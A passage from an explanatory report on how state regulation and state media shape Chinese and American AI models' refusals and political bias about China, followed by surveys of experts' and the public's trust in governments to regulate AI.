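In their third comparison, Pan and Xu look at when the Chinese models were released. ChatGLM, which had the fewest refusals, was the only one released before China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023. This suggests that the rules increased refusals, but a single early model is weak evidence, and Pan and Xu note that ChatGLM's academic origins might also explain why it answered more freely.

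The experiment with city names rules out more explanations, because the same model handled the same request differently depending on the country. Neither general caution nor an inability to tell criticism from organizing can explain that. When Liu and colleagues asked the models to classify requests in Chinese instead of helping with them, three of the four correctly labelled about 95% of simple criticism as not involving organizing. Companies' incentive to censor more than the rules require may explain why the models still refuse so much of it.

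Chinese law alone does not easily explain some of the results. American models, which no Chinese regulator approves, also refused requests about China more often than requests about other places, by about 23 percentage points. If that gap reflects a caution about China that all developers share, Chinese rules, data and company choices would account for about 39 points of the 62-point gap for Chinese models. Liu and colleagues also tested whether Chinese models were especially strict about political requests compared with other harmful ones, and found no statistically reliable difference. Their estimate was 18 points, but it disappeared when they left out GPT-4o and Gemini. The political requests in that test asked for help with acts such as rigging elections and planning coups, which many American models also refuse.

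Results also vary by language. In Chinese, the models in Liu and colleagues' experiment distinguished much less sharply between China and other countries, and often avoided a request without openly refusing. These evasions made up 23% of their political answers in Chinese but 2% in English, so a study that counted only refusals would miss much of the censorship. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a test of answers about Taiwan's sovereignty, found that DeepSeek's bias was 40 percentage points worse in English than in Chinese, the opposite of what Chinese training text should produce. The paper suggests that developers may have tuned the English answers for foreign readers, in line with Beijing's propaganda abroad, but calls this speculative.

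States can also influence models they do not regulate. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, found text from Chinese state-coordinated media in widely used training data. When they trained a model further on such text, its answers became more favourable to the Chinese government. Commercial models also answered the same questions about China's leaders and institutions more positively in Chinese than in English. Across countries, models were more favourable to governments in the languages of countries with less media freedom, although this result is only a correlation.

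A model can repeat a government's views without any instruction from that government. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt, 2025) found signs of Chinese censorship in every model it tested. Fortune (2026), reporting on a paper by Waight and colleagues and another study, noted that neither study shows that Beijing deliberately manipulated American companies' models. The problem extends well beyond China, since *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) traces state media from all 136 in the data developers use to train models.

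None of these researchers could choose which companies were subject to Chinese regulation, so they cannot measure exactly how much the rules contribute to the results. But together with published rules that require companies to restrict political content, the results are strong evidence of state influence. They show control over what AI produces, not over who may use it.

### What experts and the public expect

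In autumn 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues asked 2,778 people who had published in leading AI journals and conferences how much concern various possibilities deserved over the next thirty years (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). About 73% chose "substantial" or "extreme" for authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations. The same share chose those answers for AI helping dangerous groups make powerful tools such as engineered viruses, and 86% did for the spread of false information.

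These answers are three years old, and they measure concern rather than likelihood. Someone could think AI-powered repression improbable but be extremely concerned about it because it would be so terrible. The respondents were experts in building AI, not in how dictators behave. The question was about using AI to control people rather than restricting who may use it.

Democratic governments are not widely trusted either. In the second half of 2024 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts based in the United States. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) shows that 62% of the public and 53% of the experts had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. Yet more than half of each group worried more about regulation not going far enough than about it going too far.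 Americans who want stronger rules may therefore accept more state control of AI without trusting the officials who would exercise it.

Pew also asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted their own government, the European Union, the United States and China to regulate AI effectively (*How People Around the World View AI*, 2025). In the median country, 55% trusted their own government, but the figure ranged from 22% in Greece to 89% in India. The medians for the other powers were lower, at 53% for the European Union, 37% for the United States and 27% for China. A government choosing between American and Chinese AI may have to consider its voters' distrust of both countries.

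China was not among the 25 countries, so the survey does not show whether Chinese citizens trust their own government with AI. A survey there would be hard to interpret, because people who fear a government have reason to tell pollsters that they trust it. People in democracies may also interpret the question in different ways. Someone who trusts the state to regulate AI may be thinking of unsafe products or job losses, and might answer differently if asked whether officials should decide which citizens may use it.
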